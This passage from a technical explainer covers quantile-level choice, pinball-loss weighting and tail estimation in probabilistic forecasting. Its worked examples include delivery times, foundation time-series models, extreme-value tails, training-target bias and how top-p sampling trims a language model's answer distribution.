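| 0.5 | 25% | 14.3% | 0.57 |

*Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) makes this correction when it estimates the CRPS from a few levels, such as 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. It uses trapezoidal weights because equal weights can over-emphasise regions where the levels are dense. For the inner levels, trapezoidal weights are the same as those from the nearest-level rule.

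The correction can be large. For the delivery that took 40 minutes, weighting the seven losses by their CRPS shares gives a score of 7.1 minutes, compared with a WIS of 4.9 minutes. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast is that same distribution, the seven-level WIS averages 0.39, while the CRPS averages 0.56.

Seven evenly spaced levels do much better. Bracher and colleagues tested a WIS with the median and intervals at 30%, 60% and 90%, which uses levels from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.15. It approximated the CRPS well on a skewed distribution of counts. For the bell curve, it averages 0.54. But getting the IQR from these levels requires interpolation, and getting a 95% interval requires extrapolation.

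The weights do not change what each output should be, because each pinball loss has its minimum at its own quantile whatever its weight. Bracher and colleagues note that the WIS is a proper score for any non-negative weights, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A flexible enough model with unlimited data would therefore learn the same seven quantiles under either weighting. The weights matter when the levels have to be traded off against each other, for example when a shared trunk cannot fit all of them equally well, or when a single total is used to decide when to stop training or which of two models to keep.

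Equal weights give the outermost levels 3.8 times their CRPS share, but these levels still contribute only a small part of the total loss. For a perfect forecast of the bell curve, the expected pinball loss is 0.40 at the median and 0.06 at level 0.025. With equal weights, each outermost level contributes about 4% of the total and the median about 29%. With CRPS shares, each outermost level would contribute less than 1%.

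The losses at outer levels are also more erratic. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) scored a correct bell-curve forecast on 100,000 simulated outcomes. The individual scores were strongly skewed at levels 0.5 and 0.8, and extremely skewed at 0.95 and 0.99, where most outcomes gave a small loss and a few gave a very large one. Comparing two models by a total loss that gives extra weight to the tails may therefore require more test data.

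Some forecasters want to weight quantile levels unequally. Gneiting and Ranjan introduced a version of the CRPS for this in 2011, which Holzmann and Klar (2017) describe in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*. It multiplies the pinball loss at each level by a chosen weight before averaging. If the weight is zero below level 0.9, only the upper tenth of the distribution affects the score. Equal weights on unevenly spaced levels also emphasize some parts of the distribution over others, even if the designer didn't intend it. Designers can also reweight the tail levels explicitly.

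In the probe, the weights also vary with the size of the numbers. For each level, Piskorz and colleagues divide the language model's sampled answers by a power of ten set by the empirical quantile at that level. If the 0.05 quantile is 80 and the 0.95 quantile is 120, they divide by 10 at the lower level and by 100 at the upper one. The same pinball loss on the original scale then counts ten times as much at the lower level as at the upper level. The probe therefore minimises a weighted interval score whose weights can differ from one input to the next.

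### Midpoints for the mean and the whole distribution

Dabney and colleagues needed an estimate of the mean, because their program chose the action with the highest expected reward. They represented the distribution of rewards by N values with a probability of 1/N each, and worked out which N values come closest to the true distribution. They measured closeness by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the absolute difference between the quantiles of two distributions, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1.

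The lowest of the N values represents the quantiles at levels from 0 to 1/N, the next represents those from 1/N to 2/N, and so on. In each interval, the value with the smallest average distance to the quantiles is their median, which is the quantile at the interval's midpoint. The best levels are therefore the midpoints 1/(2N), 3/(2N), and so on up to 1 − 1/(2N). For N = 10, these are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95.

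For the nine deliveries from the first section, the midpoint levels with N = 3 are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which give quantiles of 20, 26 and 38 minutes. The 1-Wasserstein distance from these quantiles to the nine deliveries is 4.4 minutes. The levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give 22, 26 and 31 minutes, with a distance of 5.4 minutes. The true mean is 30 minutes, and the three quantiles average 28 minutes for the midpoints and 26.3 for the quartiles.

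A small Wasserstein distance guarantees a good estimate of the mean, though not necessarily an exact one, because the difference between two averages is never larger than the average absolute difference. For example, the slowest three deliveries took 31, 38 and 63 minutes, so their average is 44 but their midpoint value is 38.

Dabney and colleagues proved that the Wasserstein distance computed from a sample can, on average, have its minimum in a different place from the true distance, so they could not minimise it directly by gradient descent. The sum of pinball losses at the midpoints has its minimum in the same place as the true distance, and its gradients are correct on average even when computed from a single outcome. Midpoints also avoid uneven weights, because each level stands for exactly 1/N of the CRPS.

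Averaging the probe's seven quantiles with equal weights can give a poor estimate of the mean. For the nine deliveries, the quantiles are 18, 18, 22, 26, 31, 63 and 63 minutes, and their average is 34.4 because the slowest delivery counts twice. Weighting them by their CRPS shares gives 30.6, close to the true mean of 30. For a symmetric distribution, equal weights give the right mean because the errors at the two ends cancel.

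The quantiles should also be averaged on the original scale. Vedula and colleagues trained on the logarithms of prices. Converting a quantile of the log prices back gives the same quantile of the prices, but averaging the logarithms before converting gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the prices are equal.

### The sets in current models

Several recent sets come from time series foundation models, which train on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such models from the software company Datadog. The models predict nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and their loss is the average pinball loss over those levels. The previous version predicted a mixture of Student-T distributions, which resemble bell curves with heavier tails. Khwaja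 and colleagues switched to quantiles because the mixture output became numerically unstable as the models grew, and diverged when predictions approached zero.

Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, list two more models with the same nine levels, Moirai-2 from Salesforce and TimesFM-2.5 from Google. The widest interval such a model gives directly is 80%. One trading strategy they study is to buy electricity in one hour, store it in a battery and sell it in another. In their illustration, the worst-case profit depends on the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of the prices, which lie outside the range of the nine levels. To estimate levels outside that range, Moirai-2 feeds its predicted quantiles back into the model, generates more sets of nine, and samples the required levels from the results.

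*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 levels, which run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01 and 0.99. It includes these two extreme levels to improve the coverage of rare events. Against other models that support extreme quantiles, Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons of scores and coverage for 90%, 95% and 98% intervals. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the two extra levels. Chronos-2 uses linear interpolation for levels outside its set, including the 0.025 and 0.975 needed for a 95% interval. If outcomes are normally distributed and the 21 predictions are exact, that interval contains 96.2% of outcomes.

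The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many teams, asked for 23 quantile levels, which were the 21 that Chronos-2 uses plus 0.025 and 0.975. Bracher and colleagues explain that quantiles work at any scale, while a fixed set of bins might not have been feasible because the counts varied so much between places and over time. They note that the 23 levels give slightly more emphasis to wide intervals than the CRPS does.

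Energy forecasters often use 99 quantile levels, from 0.01 to 0.99. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition scored entries by their average pinball loss over these levels, a score equal to half the WIS. Lipiecki and Weron warn that some studies of electricity prices report this average as the CRPS, although it is half the true value. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they treat the factor of two the same way.

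Vedula and colleagues get 200 levels by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts. If the levels are the midpoints of these parts, they don't include 0.5, and the median has to be interpolated from the quantiles at 0.4975 and 0.5025. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a foundation model for tabular data, uses 999 levels, from 0.001 to 0.999. It aims to produce a full distribution for each prediction, which takes further steps after estimating the quantiles.

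The next table compares these sets. The weight columns give the ratio between the equal weight and the CRPS share, as in the earlier table. The last column gives the equal-weight average of the exact quantiles of an exponential distribution, which is right-skewed and here has a true mean of 1.

| Levels | Widest interval | Weight of outermost level | Weight of median | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
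| 7, uneven (the probe) | 95% | 3.8 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 7, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.15 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 (Toto 2.0) | 80% | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| 21 (Chronos-2) | 98% | 1.6 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 23 (COVID-19 Forecast Hub) | 98% | 2.5 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| 99, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 98% | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 200 midpoints | 99.5% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 999, from 0.001 to 0.999 | 99.8% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

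Sets that stop short of the tails underestimate the mean of this distribution, and sets with extra levels in the tails overestimate it. The seven unevenly spaced levels suit a user who wants the median, the interquartile range and two wide intervals, but not one who wants the mean.

### How many levels are enough

Vedula and colleagues tested 10, 50, 200, 500 and 1,000 levels on their three price datasets, which cover Amazon products, used cars and boats. Performance improved at first and levelled off at 200, so they used 200 in the rest of their experiments.

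A better approximation to the CRPS probably explains little of the gain. For a perfect forecast of a normally distributed outcome, twice the average pinball loss at ten midpoints is already within 1% of the CRPS. Two other effects may matter more. Going from 10 midpoints to 200 moves the lowest level from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the model learns much more of the tails. The extra levels may also give the shared layers more training signal, which Vedula and colleagues gave as one reason for their better medians.

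The plateau at 200 may not carry over to other tasks. The model had about seven billion parameters, so a few hundred more outputs added almost no computation. The training sets included 500,000 Amazon products and 350,000 cars, but only 8,000 boats. With 1,000 midpoint levels, only about four of those boats would be priced below the lowest quantile.

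## Why the outer levels are harder to learn

Predictions at levels such as 0.025 and 0.975 usually have larger errors than predictions of the median, for three reasons. Few outcomes lie beyond an outer quantile, so chance strongly affects the estimate of it. Outcomes are also sparse around it, so a wrong prediction raises the loss only slightly. And when a model trains on a sum of losses, the outer levels contribute little to the total. Giving those levels more weight increases their contribution, but the model still has few outcomes in that range to learn from.

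### Few outcomes beyond the quantile

Suppose a forecaster has 100 outcomes for one input. On average, 50 of them fall below the true median and 2.5 fall below the true 0.025 quantile. The standard deviation of the count is 5 for the median, a tenth of the average, and 1.6 for the 0.025 quantile, well over half the average. About 8% of such samples contain no outcome below the true 0.025 quantile, and an estimate from one of those samples is bound to be too high.

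### Sparse outcomes around the quantile

The estimate from a sample lies where the share of outcomes below it reaches τ. At the true quantile, that share differs from τ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/n) for n outcomes. The density f is the share of outcomes per unit of distance around the quantile, so moving the estimate by a small distance d changes the share by about f × d. Making up for an error in the share therefore takes a move equal to that error divided by f. This gives the large-sample standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true quantile:

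standard error = √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f

For 100 outcomes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives these values:

| Level | Typical error in the share | Density at the quantile | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.399 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.136 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.103 | 0.211 |
| 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.267 |

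The error in the share of outcomes below the quantile is smaller in the tail than at the median, but the density falls by more, a factor of almost seven, so the standard error of the estimated quantile more than doubles. Estimating the 0.025 quantile takes about 450 outcomes to match the precision of a median estimated from 100.

The pattern depends on the distribution. If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is the same everywhere, and the standard error is smaller at level 0.025 (0.016) than at the median (0.05). For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which is right-skewed like delivery times, the standard error is 0.016 at level 0.025, 0.1 at the median and 0.62 at level 0.975. Estimating the upper end of the interval as precisely as the median would take 39 times as many outcomes, while the lower end would need far fewer than the median.

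Low density also flattens the loss. For the standard normal, a median prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.049 to the expected pinball loss. A prediction of the 0.025 quantile that is off by 0.5 adds only 0.010 if it is too high and 0.005 if it is too low. The training loss therefore rises only slightly when an outer quantile is misplaced, and rises least when the error makes the interval too wide.

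The gradient, F(q) − τ, has the same asymmetry. At level 0.025, it can reach 0.975 when the prediction is too high, but its size never exceeds 0.025 when the prediction is too low. With plain gradient steps, a lower end that starts far below all the outcomes rises at a twentieth of the speed of a median that starts there. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each network weight, reduce this difference.

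### A small part of the summed loss

Even perfect predictions have different expected losses at different quantile levels. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, write the expected loss at the true quantile as τ times the gap between the mean of all outcomes and the mean of the outcomes below the quantile. For a standard normal, the first mean is 0 and the second is −f/τ, where f is the density at the quantile, so the expected loss equals f. It is 0.399 at the median, 0.318 at 0.25, 0.103 at 0.05 and 0.058 at 0.025.

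In the probe's seven-level set, the two outermost levels therefore contribute only about 9% of the total loss. Like the choice of weights, this matters when levels share parameters or when training stops based on the total loss. In those cases, a slight improvement in the central quantiles can outweigh damage to the outer ones.

### The probe's errors by level

Piskorz and colleagues measured the distance between each predicted quantile and a reference, the empirical quantile of 100 answers sampled from the language model. They used four synthetic datasets, with values of up to about 1, 10, 1,000 and 10,000 in size. The mean absolute errors were:

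| Level | Scale 1 | Scale 10 | Scale 1,000 | Scale 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.58 | 3.12 | 111 | 843 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 62 | 380 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 14.8 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 12.1 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 14.3 | 119 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.91 | 46 | 483 |
| 0.975 | 0.60 | 3.26 | 116 | 1,172 |

The errors at the outermost levels are 8 to 12 times the error at the median. In the smallest-scale dataset, the medians lie between −1 and 1, so an error of 0.6 is large. Even so, the 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1% of the sampled answers across the four datasets, because few answers fall where the outer predictions were wrong.

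Part of the error comes from noise in the references. The 0.025 reference depends on the third- or fourth-lowest of 100 answers, so even a perfect probe would often miss it. The error at the median sets a rough limit on this effect, because noise in the median references can account for at most the whole 0.05 measured there. If the answers to each input follow a bell curve, the noise at level 0.025 is about 2.1 times as large, so it accounts for at most 0.11 of the total error of 0.58. If the answers have exponential tails on both sides, the ratio is 6.2 and the limit rises to 0.31. The references could account for nearly all of the error only if the tails were heavier still.

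Drawing more answers for some of the test inputs would help separate the probe's errors from the noise. It would also take fairly little extra time, since on one processor the language model took 1.59 seconds to generate one answer and 3.28 seconds to generate 100.

### Reweighting the levels

The most direct way to give the outer levels more influence on training is to multiply their losses by larger weights. Brettin and Zanna call this counterbalancing, and make each weight inversely proportional to the level's expected loss so that every level contributes about equally. Since the true distribution is unknown, they use the expected losses of a standard normal, which gives weights proportional to e^(z²/2), where z is the normal quantile at that level. The formula printed in their paper omits the square, which would give the 0.05 level less weight than the median.

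Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the weight 1/(4τ(1 − τ)) in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*. They work on aircraft navigation, where engineers replace the true error distribution with an overbound, a bell curve with tails wide enough that a safety calculation does not understate the risk of a large error. They derive the weight by treating the CDF as a straight line, which is exact only if outcomes are spread evenly over a range.

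| | Equal weights | Brettin and Zanna | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight at 0.25 and 0.75 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Weight at 0.05 and 0.95 | 1 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Weight at 0.025 and 0.975 | 1 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| Outermost two levels' part of the total | 9% | 29% | 34% |

The last row shows the result of applying each scheme to the probe's seven levels and a standard normal. Equal weights already give the outermost levels 3.8 times their share in the CRPS, so both schemes move the objective further from the CRPS.

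Brettin and Zanna tested their weights on three synthetic datasets with known quantiles, training 100 networks from different random starts for each method. The weighted and unweighted networks did not differ substantially. The test was clean because it measured distance to the true quantiles rather than to noisy references. But the 19 levels ran only from 0.05 to 0.95, so the largest weight was 3.9 times that of the median, and the results provide little evidence about levels further out.

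Weighting did change the result in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. They drew 300,000 values from a mixture of three bell curves and fitted a single bell curve as a bound on the lower tail, using 100 evenly spaced levels. The levels shared most of their parameters, so improving the fit at one level could worsen it at another. The bound failed at probabilities below one in a million with equal weights, but it passed their check across the whole range with the larger tail weights.

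The weighted bound was also wider. At a probability of one in a thousand, the true quantile was −7.86, the equally weighted bound was −9.08 and the weighted bound was −11.07. On average, only 0.3 of the 300,000 values would fall below the one-in-a-million quantile, so the data gave almost no information about its location. The weights widened the bell curve, which happened to be the safe direction. Even that curve fails far enough into the tail, because its standard deviation is 2.76 and one part of the mixture has a standard deviation of 4.

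van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, chose smaller weights for the outer levels. Their network predicts rainfall over the Netherlands for the next hour from radar maps, at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. They fixed the median's weight at 1.0 and tried different values for the two upper levels, which shared a single weight. The value 0.5 gave the lowest squared error for the median on validation data. On the test data, the squared error of the median was 8.6% lower than that of the same network trained directly on the squared error. A likely reason, they suggest, is that the upper levels provide extra training signal for the shared layers.

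These weights suit the median, since its error was used to choose them. The upper outputs were still useful for detecting heavy rain. The 0.95 output detected 38% of the cases with at least 20 mm per hour, compared with 8% for the median, although 89% of its alarms were false. But van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon do not report how often rainfall was below the 0.95 prediction, so their experiment does not show whether halving the weight made that quantile less accurate.

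No choice of weights removes the sampling error. Multiplying a level's loss by a constant multiplies both its curvature around the quantile and the random variation in its gradient. These effects cancel in the standard error, so its formula contains no weight. A weight can help only when improving the fit at one level worsens it at another.

Large weights can even do harm in a shared network. With a weight of 6.8 at level 0.025, an outcome below the predicted quantile produces a gradient of 0.975 × 6.8 = 6.6, compared with 0.5 at the median. About one outcome in 40 falls below that quantile, so with a batch of 32 outcomes, the step that the shared layers take depends heavily on whether the batch contains one.

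The probe may not need much correction for competition between quantile levels, since Piskorz and colleagues count a separate network for each of the seven quantiles when they estimate how much computation it needs.

### More outcomes

Quadrupling the number of outcomes halves the standard error at every level. The outcomes can come from different inputs, because a network also learns from similar inputs. The probe's smallest-scale training set has roughly 14,400 number series with 100 answers each. Each series has two or three answers below its 0.025 quantile, but together they have about 36,000. These answers help the probe learn the outer quantiles to the extent that series with similar activations also have similar tails.

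Even a large dataset may be too small for learning the outer levels. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (Browell and Fasiolo, 2021) forecasts net load, which is electricity consumption minus the output of small local generators such as solar panels. Grid operators hold reserve power for forecast errors so large that they occur only 0.01% to 0.25% of the time, so they need quantiles much further out than 0.025. The paper uses half-hourly data for 14 regions of Great Britain from 2014 to 2017, about 70,000 values per region, and fits quantiles as far out as 0.0005 and 0.9995.

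The quantiles were reliable from 0.025 to 0.975 in ten regions, but only from 0.05 to 0.95 in the other four. Below 0.01 and above 0.99, the predicted quantiles did not match the observed frequencies in any region. Neighbouring half-hours resemble each other, so 70,000 values contain less information than 70,000 independent ones. The quantile models were also linear, so their form, rather than a lack of data, may explain part of the failure.

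### Extrapolating the tail

Browell and Fasiolo kept quantile regression for the levels where it was reliable and used extreme-value theory beyond them. According to this theory, for most common distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If the threshold u is the quantile at level α, the probability of an outcome above y is

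P(Y > y) = (1 − α)(1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit, and the limit as ξ approaches 0 is an exponential tail. Solving for y gives the quantile at any level τ above α:

q(τ) = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − α)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1]

The delivery forecast in the previous section had a 0.95 quantile of 55 minutes and a 0.975 quantile of 65. Many tails pass through both points:

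| Shape ξ | Scale σ | 0.995 quantile | 0.999 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 16.0 | 82 minutes | 92 minutes |
| 0 | 14.4 | 88 minutes | 111 minutes |
| 0.3 | 13.0 | 98 minutes | 152 minutes |

The result depends heavily on the tail's shape, and a few extreme outcomes give little information about it. Browell and Fasiolo therefore estimated one constant shape for each tail and let only the scale vary with wind speed, sunlight and the expected net load. In the 2018 test data, the resulting tails were consistent with the observed frequencies. They judged the forecasts by this consistency and by interval width, because pinball losses at single tail levels vary too much to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

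Compared with a constant scale, letting the scale vary reduced the upward reserve needed by 24.6% at the 0.01% level, but by only 3.2% at the 0.25% level. In 19% to 44% of the half-hour periods, depending on the level, it required more reserve because the uncertainty in those periods was higher than average.

Extrapolation improves precision less at moderate levels than at extreme ones. For 100 outcomes from an exponential distribution, fitting an exponential tail above the 0.9 quantile lowers the standard error of the estimated 0.975 quantile only from 0.62 to 0.53, even though the assumed shape is exactly right.

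Assuming a shape for the whole distribution can help more, because every outcome then contributes to the estimate of the tail. If 100 outcomes come from a bell curve, calculating the 0.025 quantile from their mean and standard deviation gives a standard error of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for the empirical quantile. If the assumed shape is wrong, however, the estimate has a systematic error.

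Brettin and Zanna predicted daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations with a quantile network and with a network that outputs a bell curve. The quantile network had the better CRPS at 56% of the stations, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19 of them. For rainfall, which is never negative and has a long upper tail, the bell-curve network had a worse CRPS than a network that predicted a single number.

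Piskorz and colleagues rejected a fixed shape for the probe's predictions because the distribution of the language model's answers may have several peaks. A generalised Pareto tail would be a milder assumption of the same kind. It could fit badly if a few answers had the wrong order of magnitude, since these would form a separate cluster far from the rest.

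## Which distribution the training targets define

The pinball loss at level 0.975 trains a prediction toward the 0.975 quantile of its training targets, the numbers that the loss compares with the prediction. The targets may be real outcomes, summaries of outcomes or another model's predictions. Two models with the same network, loss and levels can therefore give 95% intervals of very different widths, each correct for its own targets.

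### Four kinds of target

Suppose a delivery company has recorded 100 deliveries on each of many routes and wants the 0.975 quantile of delivery time for every route. It could build its training targets in four ways.

| Kind of target | What the company would use for one route |
|---|---|
| One outcome | The time of a single delivery |
| Many samples | All 100 times, each as a separate target |
| Empirical quantiles | The 98th of the 100 sorted times as the target at level 0.975, and the matching time at every other level |
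| One summary | The median of the 100 times, as the target at every level |

Training on one time per route targets the same quantile as training on all 100, because each time is a draw from the route's distribution. Using all 100 makes training steadier because it averages the gradient over them. With one time, the gradient is either −0.975 or 0.025, while with 100 it is the share of times below the prediction, minus 0.975.

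For a single route, training on the empirical 0.975 quantile gives the same prediction as training on the raw times, because the 98th shortest of the 100 times has the lowest average pinball loss over them. The results differ when a model makes one prediction for many routes that look alike. Training on the raw times leads to a prediction that 97.5% of all delivery times fall below, while training on empirical quantiles leads to one that 97.5% of the routes' 98th times fall below. If the routes share one distribution, only about 54% of their 98th times are below the true 0.975 quantile, so training on empirical quantiles makes the prediction too high.

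### The bias with 100 samples per input

*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* works out the size of this bias. With many outcomes per input, the empirical quantile scatters around the true quantile in roughly a bell curve, whose standard deviation is the standard error from the previous section. The pinball loss finds the τ quantile of that scatter, which is

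Q(τ) + z × √(τ(1 − τ)/M) / f

Here Q(τ) is the true quantile, z is the standard normal quantile at level τ, M is the number of outcomes per input, and f is the density at the true quantile. The bias disappears at the median, where z is zero. It is positive above the median and negative below it, so every central interval is too wide. Reducing the bias tenfold takes a hundred times as many outcomes per input.

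For a standard normal with 100 samples per input, the empirical 0.975 quantile has a standard error of 0.267. A predictor trained on the raw samples learns the true quantile, 1.96. If it is trained on the empirical quantiles instead, it learns 1.96 + 1.96 × 0.267, or about 2.48, so its nominal 95% interval contains about 98.7% of outcomes. Its interquartile range is about 14% too wide.

Training on the sample median as a single target has the opposite effect. The median of 100 samples is centered on zero with a standard error of 0.125, so the prediction at level 0.975 is 0.246. The nominal 95% interval, from −0.246 to 0.246, contains about 19% of outcomes. This interval is as wide as a 95% confidence interval for the median, and it shrinks as the number of samples per input grows until, in the limit, the model outputs the median at every level.

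To fix this, the paper keeps the empirical quantiles as targets but replaces the pinball loss with the absolute or squared error. Empirical quantiles vary from sample to sample, and a predictor trained with the absolute error learns their median, while one trained with the squared error learns their mean. Both approach the true quantile as the sample size M grows. Averaged over a dense grid of levels, the absolute error approximates the 1-Wasserstein distance between the predicted distribution and the sample.

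How well this works depends on M. The next table gives the prediction at level 0.975 for a standard normal, where the right answer is 1.96. The values are exact except those for the sample median with 100 and 10,000 outcomes, which come from the large-sample formula.

| Outcomes per input | Pinball, raw outcomes | Pinball, empirical quantiles | Absolute error, empirical quantiles | Pinball, sample median |
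|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.57 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 2.50 | 1.93 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 2.01 | 1.96 | 0.02 |

With one outcome per input, that outcome is the empirical quantile at every level. Training on it with the pinball loss gives the correct quantiles, but training with the absolute error gives the median at every level. With five outcomes per input, fitting the empirical quantiles with the absolute error gives a nominal 95% interval that contains only 74% of outcomes. With 100, the interval contains 94.7%. This small-sample bias is why Dabney and colleagues did not minimise the Wasserstein distance on sampled rewards.

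Training on raw outcomes with the pinball loss is correct in every row. The other targets make sense mainly when someone else has already reduced the outcomes to quantiles, or when storing every outcome is impractical.

The paper also suggests weighting each empirical quantile by the inverse of its variance, so that noisy targets count for less. For a bell curve, this would reduce the weight of the outer levels, which the reweighting schemes in the previous section increase. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

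### A comparison on rental prices

The paper compared the losses on Airbnb listings. A language model with four billion parameters was given a listing's description and eight similar listings with their prices, and predicted 99 quantiles of the listing's price. The outcomes were each listing's prices on at least four dates over about a year. Some of the targets therefore came from too few prices for large-sample results to apply. With four draws from a standard normal and the paper's interpolation rule, training with squared error would lead to a prediction of 0.97 at level 0.975, where the true quantile is 1.96.

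| Loss and target | Average error | CRPS skill score | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, sample median | 32.8% | 0.533 | 152% |
| Pinball, empirical quantiles | 32.7% | 0.533 | 151% |
| Absolute error, empirical quantiles | 26.6% | 0.468 | 3.6% |
| Squared error, empirical quantiles | 26.6% | 0.474 | 4.2% |

The average error is the average difference between each listing's predicted and empirical quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. The skill score is the improvement in CRPS over always predicting the overall distribution of prices, so higher is better. The width is a percentage of the listing's median price.

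The paper favors the absolute error, which had the lowest average error and the narrowest intervals. However, its theory predicts that training on the sample median gives very narrow intervals, but it gave the widest. And a range 3.6% wide can hardly contain 95% of the prices when it surrounds quantiles that are off by 27% on average.

A likely explanation is that the theory treats each listing's prices as independent draws from the distribution of prices for that description. In practice, two flats with similar descriptions can have very different prices, and each may keep its own price for months. Suppose that among listings with the same description, the typical price follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $20, and that each listing's price varies over time with a standard deviation of only $2. With many dates per listing, the four options give these 95% intervals:

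| Loss and target | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Pinball, raw prices | $61 to $139 |
| Pinball, empirical quantiles | $57 to $143 |
| Pinball, sample median | $61 to $139 |
| Absolute error, empirical quantiles | $96 to $104 |

In the experiment, the narrow interval shows how much one listing's price moves during the year, but it is centred on a guess that is often $20 off, so it contains a new listing's price only about 15% of the time. The wide intervals show what a flat with this description might cost.

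The paper calls the wide intervals impractical and attributes their better CRPS to pinball training, which optimises nearly the same quantity. But the true distribution has the lowest CRPS on average, so the better score is also evidence that the wider predictions were closer to the truth. Coverage would have helped settle the question, but the paper does not report it. The paper also did not test the pinball loss on raw prices.

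### A model's answers and the real world

Piskorz and colleagues trained their quantile probe on raw samples, which avoids the biases above. The samples were the language model's answers, so the probe estimates the quantiles of what the model would write. That distribution can differ greatly from the uncertainty about the true next value. If a model answers 7 every time, the probe should output a zero-width interval at 7, even if the true value is 12.

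Piskorz and colleagues also measured the probe's coverage, given in the previous section, against the language model's answers. They used the true next values only to check single-number predictions, so the experiment does not show how many true values fall inside the 95% intervals. On the smallest-scale dataset, the probe that predicts the mean answer had a mean squared error of 0.006 against the language model's mean answer and 0.056 against the true next value. The language model's own mean answer also had an error of 0.056 against the true value. The probe is therefore much closer to the language model than either is to the truth, though some of the error against the truth is unavoidable because most of the series contain random noise.

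Estimating real-world uncertainty from the same activations would only require changing the targets to the true next values. But each series has one true next value, compared with 100 sampled answers, so only about 360 targets in the smallest-scale training set would lie below their 0.025 quantiles. This would make the outer quantile levels much harder to learn.

### How top-p sampling trims the tails

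The distribution of answers also depends on the sampling settings. A language model generates text one token at a time, and Llama-2-7B, the main model in these experiments, writes each digit of a number as a separate token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities, and Piskorz and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves them unchanged. They also set top-p to 0.95, so the sampler draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

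Suppose the model is about to write a two-digit number, and its probabilities for the first digit are 60% for 2, 30% for 3, 6% for 4, 3% for 5 and 1% for 9. The digits 2, 3 and 4 add up to 96%, so the sampler discards 5 and 9. If all second digits are equally likely, the 0.975 quantile falls from about 55 to about 46, while the median stays at about 28. A probe trained on these samples learns the lower 0.975 quantile.

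Top-p can remove up to 5% of the probability at each step, so a number of five tokens can lose up to 23%. Cuts to the sign, the leading digit and the point where the number ends matter most, because these largely determine its value. Cuts to later digits barely change it. Top-p removes unlikely tokens whether or not they lead to extreme numbers, so it can also remove values between two peaks.

For example, if the cut removes the lowest and highest 2.5% of a bell curve, the 0.975 quantile of the remainder is 1.66 standard deviations above the mean. A nominal 95% interval then contains only about 90% of the answers the model would give without the cut. Coverage measured on trimmed samples would still be 95%.

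### How often language models' own intervals contain the truth

A user can also ask a language model directly for an interval. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search a collection of about 320,000 earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%.

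Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. Asking for a specific level helped, as GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% when the prompt did not mention 90%. More reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but made little difference for GPT-5.1. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since may be closer to 90%.

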